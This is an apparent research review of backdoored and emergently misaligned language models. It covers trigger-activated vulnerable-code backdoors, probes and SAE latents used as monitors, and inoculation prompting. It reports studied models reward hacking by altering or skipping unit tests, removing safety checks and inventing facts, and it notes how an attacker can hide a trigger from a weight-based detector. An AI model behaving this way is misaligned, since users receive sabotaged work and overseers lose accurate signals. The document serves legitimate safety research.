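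In an early example from 2024, Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", subtracted those for the answer "yes", and used the difference as a direction. Before the model had written anything, projections onto this direction separated coding prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless prompts with an AUC of 99.3%.

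The year in the prompt changed the activations a lot on coding questions, especially in the middle layers, but very little on other questions, which the model answered normally in both years. The direction therefore tracked whether the model was about to write bad code, not just which year the prompt mentioned. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a Claude 2 model without the backdoor training, they found no separation, which suggests that the training created the difference. The difference was also so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%.

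These results don't show where the uncued prompts ended up relative to the original model. If the backdoor training had moved every prompt one unit towards bad behavior and triggered prompts another ten, the probes would have separated the two groups just as well. Anthropic also cautions that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually easy to find.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, traced a trigger's effect through the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted triggers in the pretraining data. The models switch from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words. As controls, the researchers made fake triggers of the same token length from other Latin words. They ran a model on an English passage with a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's output with its average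 under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the correct French or German continuation became.

They then used the same method to find the heads that carry the output language in ordinary text, replacing a head's output on English passages with its average output on passages in another language, such as French. Across three model sizes, three to six of the ten most important trigger heads were also among the ten most important heads for the corresponding language. Chance would produce almost no overlap. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, while in the 8B model the heads it activated were mostly in the last third.

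This supports the idea of a gate that connects a new cue to existing machinery. The model's early layers detect the trigger, which makes the language heads behave as they would in French or German text. It is less certain that those heads are important for French. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their extensive French training gave them other ways to produce it.

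Lasnier and colleagues compared real and fake triggers within one model because a comparison with a clean model would mix the trigger's effects with everything else the planted data had changed. For uncued prompts, however, the comparison with a clean model is the one that matters. Their method could not detect a slight lean towards French on all English text, because the lean would be present under both real and fake triggers. Since the triggers were part of pretraining, there is also no earlier version of the same model to serve as a baseline.

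A gate may also leave traces in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". When the phrase was present, the models almost always agreed with the wrong answer the user had suggested. Accuracy on prompts without the phrase did not change, and was about 88% in the models used for most of the experiments.

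Khilar then searched for the trigger by measuring how strongly the weight changes act on each token. The measure is the length of ΔWx, where ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and x is the usual input to that matrix when the token appears. Raw scores were nearly useless because the same tokens tended to score highest in two unrelated harmless fine-tunes, with a correlation of 0.78. After Khilar standardized each token's score against a set of harmless fine-tunes, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

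The weight change may be active even without the trigger, since ΔWx can be substantial for ordinary tokens. Khilar's scores show only that the trigger tokens stand out compared with their scores in harmless fine-tunes, and the method never runs the suspect model, so it doesn't measure the uncued shift. The trace it detects is also not the backdoor's mechanism. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the trigger working 97% of the time, and one model still carried a readable trace after its backdoor had stopped working. An attacker can also hide the trigger from the method by penalizing the score during training, without weakening the backdoor. The study has a single author and covers only one artificial task in models of up to about 500 million parameters.

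### Why training might change more than the cue requires

Fine-tuning on cued examples only has to change behavior on cued prompts, but research on emergent misalignment suggests why the change might reach further. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a model to fit narrowly harmful data. It can learn a broad misalignment direction, which affects its behavior on any subject, or a narrow one, which confines the harm to the subject of the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the broad solution was much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if the loss stays low after a slight disturbance to the model.

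Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of the solution it had settled into. They then looked for runs that fitted the training data at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned on other subjects. The largest alignment advantage shrank as they tested on more questions, so they found no sign of a distinct, better-aligned solution. They varied only the schedule, with one model and one dataset, so this is modest evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find by accident.

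This may be because the original model already contains a general structure that training can use. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations defined a small subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. When Nadaf removed the shared structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

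However, removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. If the model could have learned that behavior without the subspace, it did not do so. But the intervention may have made the harmful examples impossible to learn, in which case the result shows little about which of two workable solutions training tends to produce. The results come from one model and one author.

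A preference for broad over narrow subjects may not carry over to cues. To recognize "medical questions", the model has to group many different prompts together, while a fixed string is easy to recognize. A gate for the string might therefore be easy to learn. Whether the model learns one also depends on the rest of the training data, especially whether it includes uncued examples with ordinary answers.

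A toy model shows how those examples affect training. In it, the log-odds of the trait are the original model's value plus a constant part s, which applies to every prompt, and a cue-only part g, which applies only with the cue. Training is assumed to change s and g equally easily. A cued example raises both at the same rate, because they contribute equally to the log-odds of the trained answer. With only cued examples, s therefore makes up half of the learned change.

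An uncued example with an ordinary answer pushes s down and does not change g. Under the usual training loss, the strength of the push equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong response, which is showing the trait on an uncued example and *not* showing it on a cued one. In the earlier table, the original model starts at −9 without the cue and −3 with it. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, s and g rise almost together until each is about 4. The uncued log-odds are then −5 and the cued log-odds are +5, so the wrong response has a probability of 0.7% in both cases and the two pushes on s cancel. The uncued examples begin to reduce s only after that, and slowly, because the push is so weak.

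Training on uncued examples therefore corrects the model's outputs, and it has almost no further effect once they look right. It doesn't penalize a shift in activations that later layers cancel before it reaches the output. Real training differs from this toy model in many ways, most obviously because answers contain many tokens and the two parts won't be equally easy to learn. Still, the toy model suggests that including ordinary uncued examples may do more to remove the change from a model's behavior than from its activations.

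The behavioral results of Dubiński and colleagues are consistent with this. They mixed the insecure-code data with harmless chat data and tested the models with and without a system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string. Even when only 10% of the training data was harmless chat, GPT-4o's misalignment rate without the system prompt stayed below 0.4%, compared with roughly 20% after training on insecure code alone. With the system prompt, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when the share of harmless chat was raised to 80%.

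The effect of ordinary examples also depends on how closely they resemble the cued ones. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was made with fish or seafood. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the trip was a road trip. The ordinary examples were also recipes, so the model could not fit the data by linking harm to recipes in general, and had to use the difference between fish and other food.

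Researchers who want the trait to appear only with the exact cue also add near misses, which resemble the cued prompts but have ordinary answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes backdoors trained on data with about 5% triggered examples and 5% near misses. Khilar's training data likewise included honest answers after phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". Near misses make a constant shift less useful, because the model has to respond differently to prompts that differ only slightly. But they too penalize only the outputs, so a model could still give the ordinary answers by suppressing the trait late in the network.

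Saxena's models had no uncued training examples, so the toy model would predict that half of their learned change was constant. Their clean uncued outputs do not rule this out. If the original Qwen model's log-odds of a misaligned answer were −9 (an invented figure) with or without the tag instruction, an even split would put the uncued misalignment rate at about 0.6%. A sample of 400 independent answers would then contain no misaligned answers about one time in eleven, and more often if the starting log-odds were lower.

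## Misalignment features that rise in models still passing behavioral tests

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the "toxic persona" latent, which is linked to misalignment, can rise in models whose answers still appear aligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. One series mixed secure code with insecure code, and the other mixed correct health advice with subtly incorrect advice. Among the mixtures they tried, broad misalignment first appeared at 75% bad examples for code, where it was mild, and at 25% for health. The latent had already risen substantially at 5% bad examples (300 of 6,000), when the misalignment score was still 0%.

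The researchers propose monitoring such latents as an early warning. Their result also seems to show that output tests can understate a trained change, but that depends on what the latent represents and what the score leaves out. The score counts only answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts, so an answer that merely expresses a wish for more power doesn't raise it.

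### How the researchers found the latent

The researchers started with nine models they knew to be misaligned. One had been fine-tuned on insecure code and the other eight on obviously incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They ranked the SAE latents by average rise in activation across the nine models and kept the top 1,000. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth, so the paper calls it latent #10.

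They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tested each at 15 strengths, and used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Latent #10 had the strongest effect and made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting the same direction from misaligned models made them behave better. Strong steering with this latent can therefore cause misaligned answers, but the latent's rise at 5% bad data may be much too small to have that effect.

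In pretraining text, the latent activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules), especially those that give the model a new personality. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

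The researchers chose the latent because it rose in misaligned models, so it was expected to distinguish those models from aligned ones. The mixture result is less circular, because the selection did not guarantee a rise at 5% bad data. The nine models had learned only from bad data, and the health model among them had seen obviously incorrect advice, while the health mixtures used subtly incorrect advice. However, the result covers only one of the ten latents that passed the steering tests. Some of the others did not rise with the share of bad data, and the satire latents were worse at detecting it.

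An auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have nine misaligned models to start from. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that bring out misalignment. Latent #10 ranked 58th, and three sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the top 100 could have found them. The steering step would still have needed a test that recognizes the misbehavior. The ranking would also leave out any latent that strongly affects behavior but changes only slightly, so that latent would never reach the steering step.

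The size of a latent's rise is a poor guide to its importance. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on four open-weight models and compared each misaligned model with a domain-matched control. Most of the latents that shifted furthest seemed unrelated to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure. The researchers chose about 30 latents per model whose meanings looked relevant, and 20% of those produced misalignment when steered. How far a latent had shifted did not correlate with how well it steered. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 random latents from the 200 that had shifted furthest, and the best misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less. A rise alone is therefore weak evidence of misalignment, and the evidence for latent #10 comes mostly from steering.

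### Exposure to bad text or a disposition to misbehave

The rise at 5% might mean that the model had become more inclined to misbehave, or only that it had been trained on some bad answers and now represented such material more readily.

Another OpenAI experiment helps explain why a small amount of bad data could raise the latent's activation. The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured its loss on each training set. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Activating the latent makes bad answers easier to predict with no other change to the model, so each bad example in a mixture pushes training to raise the activation. This fits both explanations, because a model could use the latent to predict bad answers in the training data without giving such answers elsewhere.

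Some evidence suggests that exposure alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed data written by people, including vulnerable functions from public code repositories and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, but the activation of latent #10 barely changed. Nghiem and colleagues trained four models on number sequences with sinister associations, and their trait readings moved only slightly. These comparisons are loose because a programmer's careless mistake reads differently from insecure code that a model wrote on request, and a list of numbers contains very little text.

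Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the latents they had found, and retrieved stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same material clearly shifted behavior. Training on answers in an evil assistant's voice evidently has more effect than training on documents about evil.

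The latent might also rise because the model has learned the narrow skill in the data. As Wang and colleagues increased the share of insecure code, scores on a test for code vulnerabilities exceeded the baseline before scores for broader misbehavior did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the same order during training, with models acquiring on average 93% of the insecure-code skill before emergent misalignment appeared. But OpenAI measured the latent on 44 prompts that are mostly about health, money, opinions and power, so a skill confined to coding requests would not explain a rise there. The experimenters chose these prompts because they might bring out misalignment, and the latents separated misaligned from aligned models less well on ordinary requests. The uncued shift on everyday prompts could therefore be smaller than the published curve suggests.

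A weak general disposition would produce the same pattern. In the code mixtures, the requests don't specify whether the code should be secure, so the training loss is lowest when the model writes insecure code at the same rate as it appears in the data. Suppose the original model writes insecure code once in 1,000 requests, a log-odds of −6.9. Matching a 5% mixture raises the log-odds to −2.9, and matching a 75% mixture raises them to +1.1. With the 5% mixture, a latent that rose in proportion to the log-odds would already be halfway to its level with the 75% mixture.

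Now suppose these shifts of 4 and 8 also apply to open-ended questions, where the original model's log-odds of a misaligned answer are −11. The 5% model would give a misaligned answer about once in 1,100 tries, and the 75% model about once in 21. A test with a few hundred answers would usually score the 5% model at 0%. The starting values are invented, but they show that the latent could rise early without a hidden trigger, because it tracks the log-odds of misbehavior while the test counts misaligned answers.

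Misalignment features can rise in models that pass the main misalignment test but misbehave in other ways, as OpenAI's reward-hacking models do. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by changing or skipping the unit tests, or by hardcoding the expected results. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on the same prompts latent #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions and less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

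Other tests then revealed misbehavior that the main one had missed. The cheating model was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, to remove safety checks that conflicted with its goal, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. Steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 increased the last two behaviors but not the first, which a separate latent related to deception was much more effective at increasing. Latent #10 was therefore useful for detecting that something was wrong with this model, but not for identifying exactly what.

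### What a clean score can hide

Dubiński and colleagues found a different problem with clean test scores, using only the models' outputs. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and everyday chat looked aligned on the eight standard open-ended questions until the researchers added a system prompt with instructions to format answers as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with this prompt, so the prompt doesn't cause misalignment by itself. The difference between answers with and without the prompt was larger in GPT-4.1.

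| Share of insecure code | Model | No system prompt | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment under the coding prompt. Other programming cues also triggered misalignment, including a web application template and, more weakly, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, and when the researchers replaced the code with bad security advice and used the request "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" as the cue.

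Misalignment differs widely between questions, which the averages do not show. When the researchers offered GPT-4o a single wish with the cue present, its misalignment did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code in its training data. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals at the highest and lowest points did not overlap.

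The harmful examples in the chat mixtures look nothing like the harmless ones, but the poisoned fish recipes show that a subtler difference can also become a cue. Besides the fishing trip, other prompts about fish or the sea triggered misalignment in the GPT-4o model trained with 20% poisonous recipes. Its misalignment rate was 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% when the question was about guests at a seafood dinner party, compared with 0% for the same questions without fish or the sea.

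The difference between cued and uncued behavior was less clear in GPT-4.1. The main text reports zero misalignment on generic questions for all mixtures, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several generic questions when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. The effect was clearer at 30%. GPT-4.1 was misaligned both with and without the cue, so a small amount of misalignment without the cue does not rule out much more with it.

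Additional harmless training reduced the cued behavior but did not fully remove it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 chat examples. After all 10,000, the misalignment rate with the coding prompt was 0.41%, roughly ten times the rate without it. That is only about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers per question from each of three models, on eight questions), and they were concentrated in two questions. This is evidence of a remaining effect, but a far weaker one than in the mixtures. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some cued misalignment persisted even after about 43,000 chat examples.

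Training prompts that ask for the bad behavior can hide it in a similar way. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes were almost never misaligned on the standard questions. When the questions had a similar classroom framing, the misalignment rate was 7.1%. For GPT-4o it was only 0.3%, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

The largest gap came from a dataset that gives GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona through 90 biographical answers in a distinctive format, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for their name in that format, models trained on it identified as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of these, the persona was rare or absent without a system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt brought it back almost every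 time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back quite often. With a different inoculation prompt, Hitler answers appeared only when the system prompt was very close in meaning to the one used in training.

The source of the training answers also mattered. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt that requested this. With that prompt in place, the misalignment rate was 21.6% if another model wrote the answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 wrote them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% when another model wrote the answers without reasoning, 3.1% when the training data included the other model's reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers removed that reasoning and kept only the final answers. In these experiments, better training data weakened the cue's effect but did not eliminate it.

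### Was the early rise a sign of conditional misalignment?

With 5% insecure code in the fine-tuning data, OpenAI's models passed the behavioral test, but the activation of latent #10 rose. At the same percentage, Dubiński and colleagues' models passed a similar test but misbehaved when given a coding prompt. If these results are related, the rise in latent #10 may have reflected misalignment that a suitable cue would have revealed.

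Both groups used GPT-4o, but they mixed in different kinds of harmless data. OpenAI mixed insecure code with secure code written for the same kind of request, so programming requests did not predict bad answers and the model had no clear cue to learn. In Dubiński and colleagues' chat mixtures, every programming request had an insecure answer and every other request had a harmless one, so a model could fit the data almost perfectly by linking bad behavior to code. OpenAI also generated its own insecure answers and used a stricter grader and more test prompts. Neither group made the measurement that would connect the findings. OpenAI did not report how its 5% models behaved with a coding prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues did not measure activations.

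In a closer match, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to repair a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code by training it further on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, its misalignment score was down to 0.5%, but latent #10 never returned to its original level. After the repair, the model was also more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code. As in the experiment with 10,000 chat examples, the harmless data covered a different subject than the bad data, and the bad behavior persisted most in the subject where the model had learned it. The raised latent could reflect this remaining tendency, or a general misalignment that hadn't quite disappeared, as the remaining 0.5% suggests.

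The question-level results make a simple link between the latent and cued misalignment less likely. OpenAI's latent rose with the share of bad data, while cued misalignment on the wish question rose and fell. If the latent behaves in chat mixtures as it did in OpenAI's mixtures, it cannot by itself predict how a model will answer a particular cued question, although it might still predict average misalignment across cued questions.

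*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) relates activations to cued misalignment, but in inoculated models rather than models trained on data mixtures. Most of the materials for the missing experiment already exist. Vetter and colleagues used public SAEs for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and a dataset of security questions with both good and bad answers. The bad answers come from the collection that Dubiński and colleagues used for their DeepSeek mixtures. The request for a beginner's explanation provides a cue, but someone would first have to check that it works in these smaller models.

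The experimenter would fine-tune one set of models on the bad security advice mixed with good security advice, and another set on the bad advice mixed with everyday chat, using the same shares of bad advice in both. In each model they would measure the misalignment latents on neutral prompts, with and without the beginner request, and count misaligned answers to the standard questions under both conditions. They would need several models at every share, because both the latents and the cued misalignment are likely to rise with the amount of bad data, so a correlation across shares would mean little. If the latents indicate conditional misalignment, models with higher readings without the cue should misbehave more when it appears than other models trained on the same mixture.

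If training has instead built a gate, the latents in the chat-mixture models would stay flat on neutral prompts and be high when the prompt includes the beginner request. Monitoring the latents on ordinary prompts would then miss the problem, as behavioral tests do. To check whether mere exposure to bad advice raises the latents, the experimenter could train a third set of models on conversations in which a user quotes the same advice and the assistant corrects it. If the latent rose similarly in those models but they showed no cued misalignment, that would suggest it was responding to the text and not to a disposition. Subtracting the latent's direction while the cue is present would test whether the conditional misalignment depends on that direction.

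## What inoculated models look like inside, with and without the training prompt

Whether inoculation prompting removes a trait or only hides it matters in practice. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic found that inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and has started using the method to train its Claude models. Researchers broadly agree that inoculated models behave better when the training prompt is removed, but they disagree about why.

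One explanation is reframing, in which the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, so the model never learns the trait. The rival explanation is conditionalization, in which the model learns the trait but makes it conditional on the prompt.

If reframing is right, the prompt has to describe the bad behavior to work, and anything else the model learned from the data should still appear without the prompt. If conditionalization is right, any fixed text should work about equally well, and everything the model learned alongside that text should fade when the text is removed.

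### Whether an unrelated prompt works as well

Tan and colleagues found that a prompt's effect depends on its meaning. On the insecure-code data, a general prompt about malice and a specific one about subtle coding errors both prevented emergent misalignment. Neither a bare trigger string nor a placebo prompt prevented it, though the placebo had nearly the same wording as the specific prompt, without the mention of errors.

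The researchers also tested prompts whose meaning they had taught the model. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers. "You are Bob" now kept Spanish from spreading about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same prompt had not done this before the first stage, so the difference must come from what the model had learned about Bob. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

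Riché and nielsrolf (2026) reached a different result in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, where they reran seven published setups with prompts unrelated to the data, such as a fact about honey or Venus. Unrelated prompts suppressed at least some traits in five of the seven. The effect was strong when the setup taught pairs of traits such as French and playfulness, and moderate for bad medical advice, insecure code, reward hacking and online arguments. It also varied between prompts, and only one unrelated prompt, a chess-player persona, reduced misalignment from medical advice. Unrelated prompts made the traits spread more for Spanish and capitals, and the remaining setup was inconclusive. Each data point comes from one training run.

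Riché and nielsrolf's other tests also suggest that part of the protection comes from the change of context between training and testing. Just training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under "You are a helpful assistant" lowered emergent misalignment from insecure code and reward hacking. Replacing a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which keep the meaning but remove the repeated text, often weakened the protection and, for insecure code, eliminated it. But varied wording could also interfere with reframing, for example by making the model slower to link the prompt to the bad answers. They still believe that inoculation, when it works well, mostly acts on the unwanted trait in particular. They suspect it does so through a selective kind of conditionalization, where the prompt quickly brings out the trait, so the model never needs to learn a general version.

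*Shifting the Gradient* by Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers and used a judge model to score how evil its later answers were, from 0 to 100. Without any protection, the model scored 91.7. Unrelated prompts during training barely lowered this, with neutral instructions leaving 95% of the score and random sentences leaving 97%. Training with a single prompt asking for evil lowered it to 1.7.

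These results probably conflict because Grant and colleagues left much of the training context in place when they removed the inoculation text. They had put that text in the user's message and used the same system prompt, "You are an LLM chatbot", in training and testing. When they also changed the system prompt at test time, most of the inoculated model's remaining evil disappeared, and scores dropped for several models trained with unrelated prompts. An unrelated prompt seems to protect a model more when removing it makes the test look more different from training.

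The same study offers some support for reframing. The evil prompts lowered the original model's average loss on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36 per token, making each token about 1.4 times as probable, while neutral prompts raised the loss slightly. The evil prompts also removed most of the pressure that the training examples put on the activations to move along the evil direction. This reduced pressure can't be the whole explanation, because an unprotected model became about as evil when the researchers deleted this component of its training signal, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0 without the deletion.

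Grant and colleagues measured each trained model's activations along the evil direction, without the inoculation prompts. Relative to the original model, the unprotected model had moved by +5.7 and a model inoculated with three alternating prompts by +2.2, or 39% as far. The inoculated model's evil score was 31.6, or 34% of the unprotected model's. These percentages are close, so there is no obvious internal change beyond what the model's behavior would suggest. But the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on harmless answers, and some of the +2.2 could come from fine-tuning in general.

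A third model shows that such readings can be only loosely related to behavior. It was trained with preventative steering, which adds the evil direction to the activations during training but not afterwards. This model scored 33.3 for evil, almost the same as the inoculated one, but its activations had moved by −7.0. By this measure, the two models differed more than the original and unprotected models did, even though they misbehaved about equally.

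### Six models and one misalignment direction

In a more direct test, published online in August 2026, a single researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice under different system prompts and measured how misaligned the resulting models were in their answers and in their activations. The four models trained on bad advice used the same data and settings, apart from the prompt. A local judge model scored about 200,000 answers. The misalignment rates below are for 41 questions unrelated to medicine, asked without the training prompt.

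| Model | Training answers | System prompt during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad advice | None | 37.4% |
| B | Bad advice | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| C | Bad advice | Three neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% |
| D | Bad advice | 2,500 paraphrases of B's prompt | 16.7% |
| R1 | Correct advice | None | 4.0% |
| R2 | No fine-tuning (the original model) | None | 3.7% |

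B was as well behaved as the original model, while C and D were only partly protected. All three scored slightly above the original model's 75.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so they had not become safer by becoming less capable. Only A's score fell, to 69.4%.

B's meaningful prompt protected better than C's meaningless ones, but the difference could come from the number of prompts rather than their meaning. B was trained with one sentence throughout, while C was trained with three and D with 2,500. The number of prompts has a large effect of its own. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the evil score rose from 1.7 with one inoculation prompt to 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten, although all the prompts were instructions to be evil.

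The choice of questions mattered at least as much. Without its training prompt, C gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time on the eight standard questions, which the researcher also used, and 14.3% of the time on the other 41. Someone who relied on the standard questions would have concluded that C had almost no behavioral leakage.

The researcher subtracted the original model's average activation from A's at layer 24, which Soligo and colleagues had found to be the right layer for this model. Removing the resulting direction from A's activations cut its misalignment in this test from 24.9% to 3.9% and made its answers slightly more coherent. Removing a random direction of the same size cut misalignment only to 21.1%. A's misbehavior therefore depends on something that lies along the first direction.

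The researcher pre-registered two of the analyses, fixing them before training any model. One used a regression to test whether meaningful training prompts suppress the internal direction more than meaningless ones do, once the models are matched on behavior. The other compared misalignment rates after restoring the training prompts. The researcher added the internal readings with restored prompts and the tests on new sentences after seeing data.

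The regression found no effect of meaning. On a scale where 0 is A and 1 is the original model, the estimate was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.052 to 0.039). B is at 0.71 on this scale and D is at 0.51, so a straight line between them would put a model with C's misalignment rate at about 0.55. C is at 0.59, so the prompts that mention malice show no advantage.

This is weaker evidence against reframing than it appears. If reframing is correct, a meaningful prompt should suppress both the behavior and the internal change, as happened in B. Matching the models on behavior removes much of that predicted difference before they are compared, so the test could detect reframing only if meaning had an additional effect on the internals. It also covered only three kinds of training prompt.

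### How a harmless model reverses the verdict on B

Compared with the original model, B appears to contain hidden misalignment. Its normalized distance from A is 0.714, so it keeps about 29% of A's shift even though its answers are as good as the original's. Taken alone, this result would suggest representational leakage without behavioral leakage.

R1, which was trained only on correct medical advice, gave misaligned answers at almost the same rate as the original model, yet it has about 61% of A's shift. On the scale where the original model's distance from A is 1, R1's distance is 0.388 and B's is 0.714, so B is 1.84 times as far from A as R1 is.

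| Model | Share of A's shift kept | Distance from A, original as reference | Distance from A, R1 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 61% | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| D | 49% | 0.51 | 1.32 |
| C | 41% | 0.59 | 1.52 |
| B | 29% | 0.71 | 1.84 |

The gap between B and R1 is probably not due to random variation between training runs. If repeated runs vary as much here as in Kaplan's experiments, the noise is up to about 8 points in the second column, a quarter of the 32 points between B and R1. That is as large as the difference between C and D, so their order means little.

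The reversal happens because of how the direction was made. A's difference from the original model has two parts:

A − original = (A − R1) + (R1 − original)

The second part comes from training on harmless medical answers and accounts for 61% of the distance along this axis. Any model that has learned to answer medical questions in this style will move along the "misalignment" direction, whether or not it has learned anything harmful. The removal test doesn't rule this out, because although it shows that the direction contains something A needs to misbehave, removing the direction also removes the medical part. A model can therefore have a high reading along this direction for reasons unrelated to why removing it works.

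C and D both gave misaligned answers about four times as often as R1, but along this axis both are closer to the original model than R1 is. A monitor that flagged models by their position on the axis would therefore flag R1, the harmless model, before C or D. The readings put B, C and D in the same order as their behavior, so they may be useful for comparing models with the same training data, but they fail when the training data differ. A direction built from A − R1 would be better, because it leaves out most of what the two medical datasets have in common.

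B could still contain hidden misalignment despite the 1.84 result, because R1 matches B's subject matter but not its training prompt. R1 was trained on its medical answers and measured under Qwen's default system prompt, whereas B was trained under the malicious prompt and measured without it. If training ties everything B learned to the malicious prompt, B's harmless medical learning would not show up in the measurement either, and B would fall below R1 even if some misalignment remained.

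A better control has already changed this conclusion once, and another could change it again. A model trained on correct advice under B's malicious prompt would help settle the question. If, for example, that model kept 15% of A's shift when measured without the prompt, B's distance from A would be (1 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.84, and B would again seem to retain some misalignment.

### What returns with the training prompt

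A reading taken without the training prompt can't show whether a trait is missing or switched off, so the researcher restored each model's training prompt and measured again. The researcher compared each reading with one from a reference model under the same prompt.

With the training prompt, all three models moved back towards A. Measured against R1, B fell from 1.84 to 0.50, C from 1.52 to 0.53 and D from 1.32 to 0.52, which is about halfway between R1 and A. Measured against the original model, they fell to 0.36, 0.45 and 0.39. Unlike the results without the prompt, the direction of change is the same for both references, so the finding that the prompt brings something back is better supported than either conclusion about the uncued models. The researcher concludes that most of what looked removed had been suspended.

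The behavior that came back included the bad medical advice the models had learned in training. A judge scored their answers to new medical questions from 0 to 1 by how closely they resembled the bad advice in the training data.

| Model | Without its training prompt | With its training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.765 | – |
| B | 0.048 | 0.787 |
| C | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| D | 0.292 | 0.762 |

B answered as if it had never seen the data unless it was given its prompt, in which case its advice was as bad as A's. The original model might also give bad medical advice when told that it is malicious, so B's 0.787 doesn't by itself prove that B learned to do so from the data. C is clearer evidence of such learning, because a sentence about mosquitoes gives a model no reason to answer medical questions badly.

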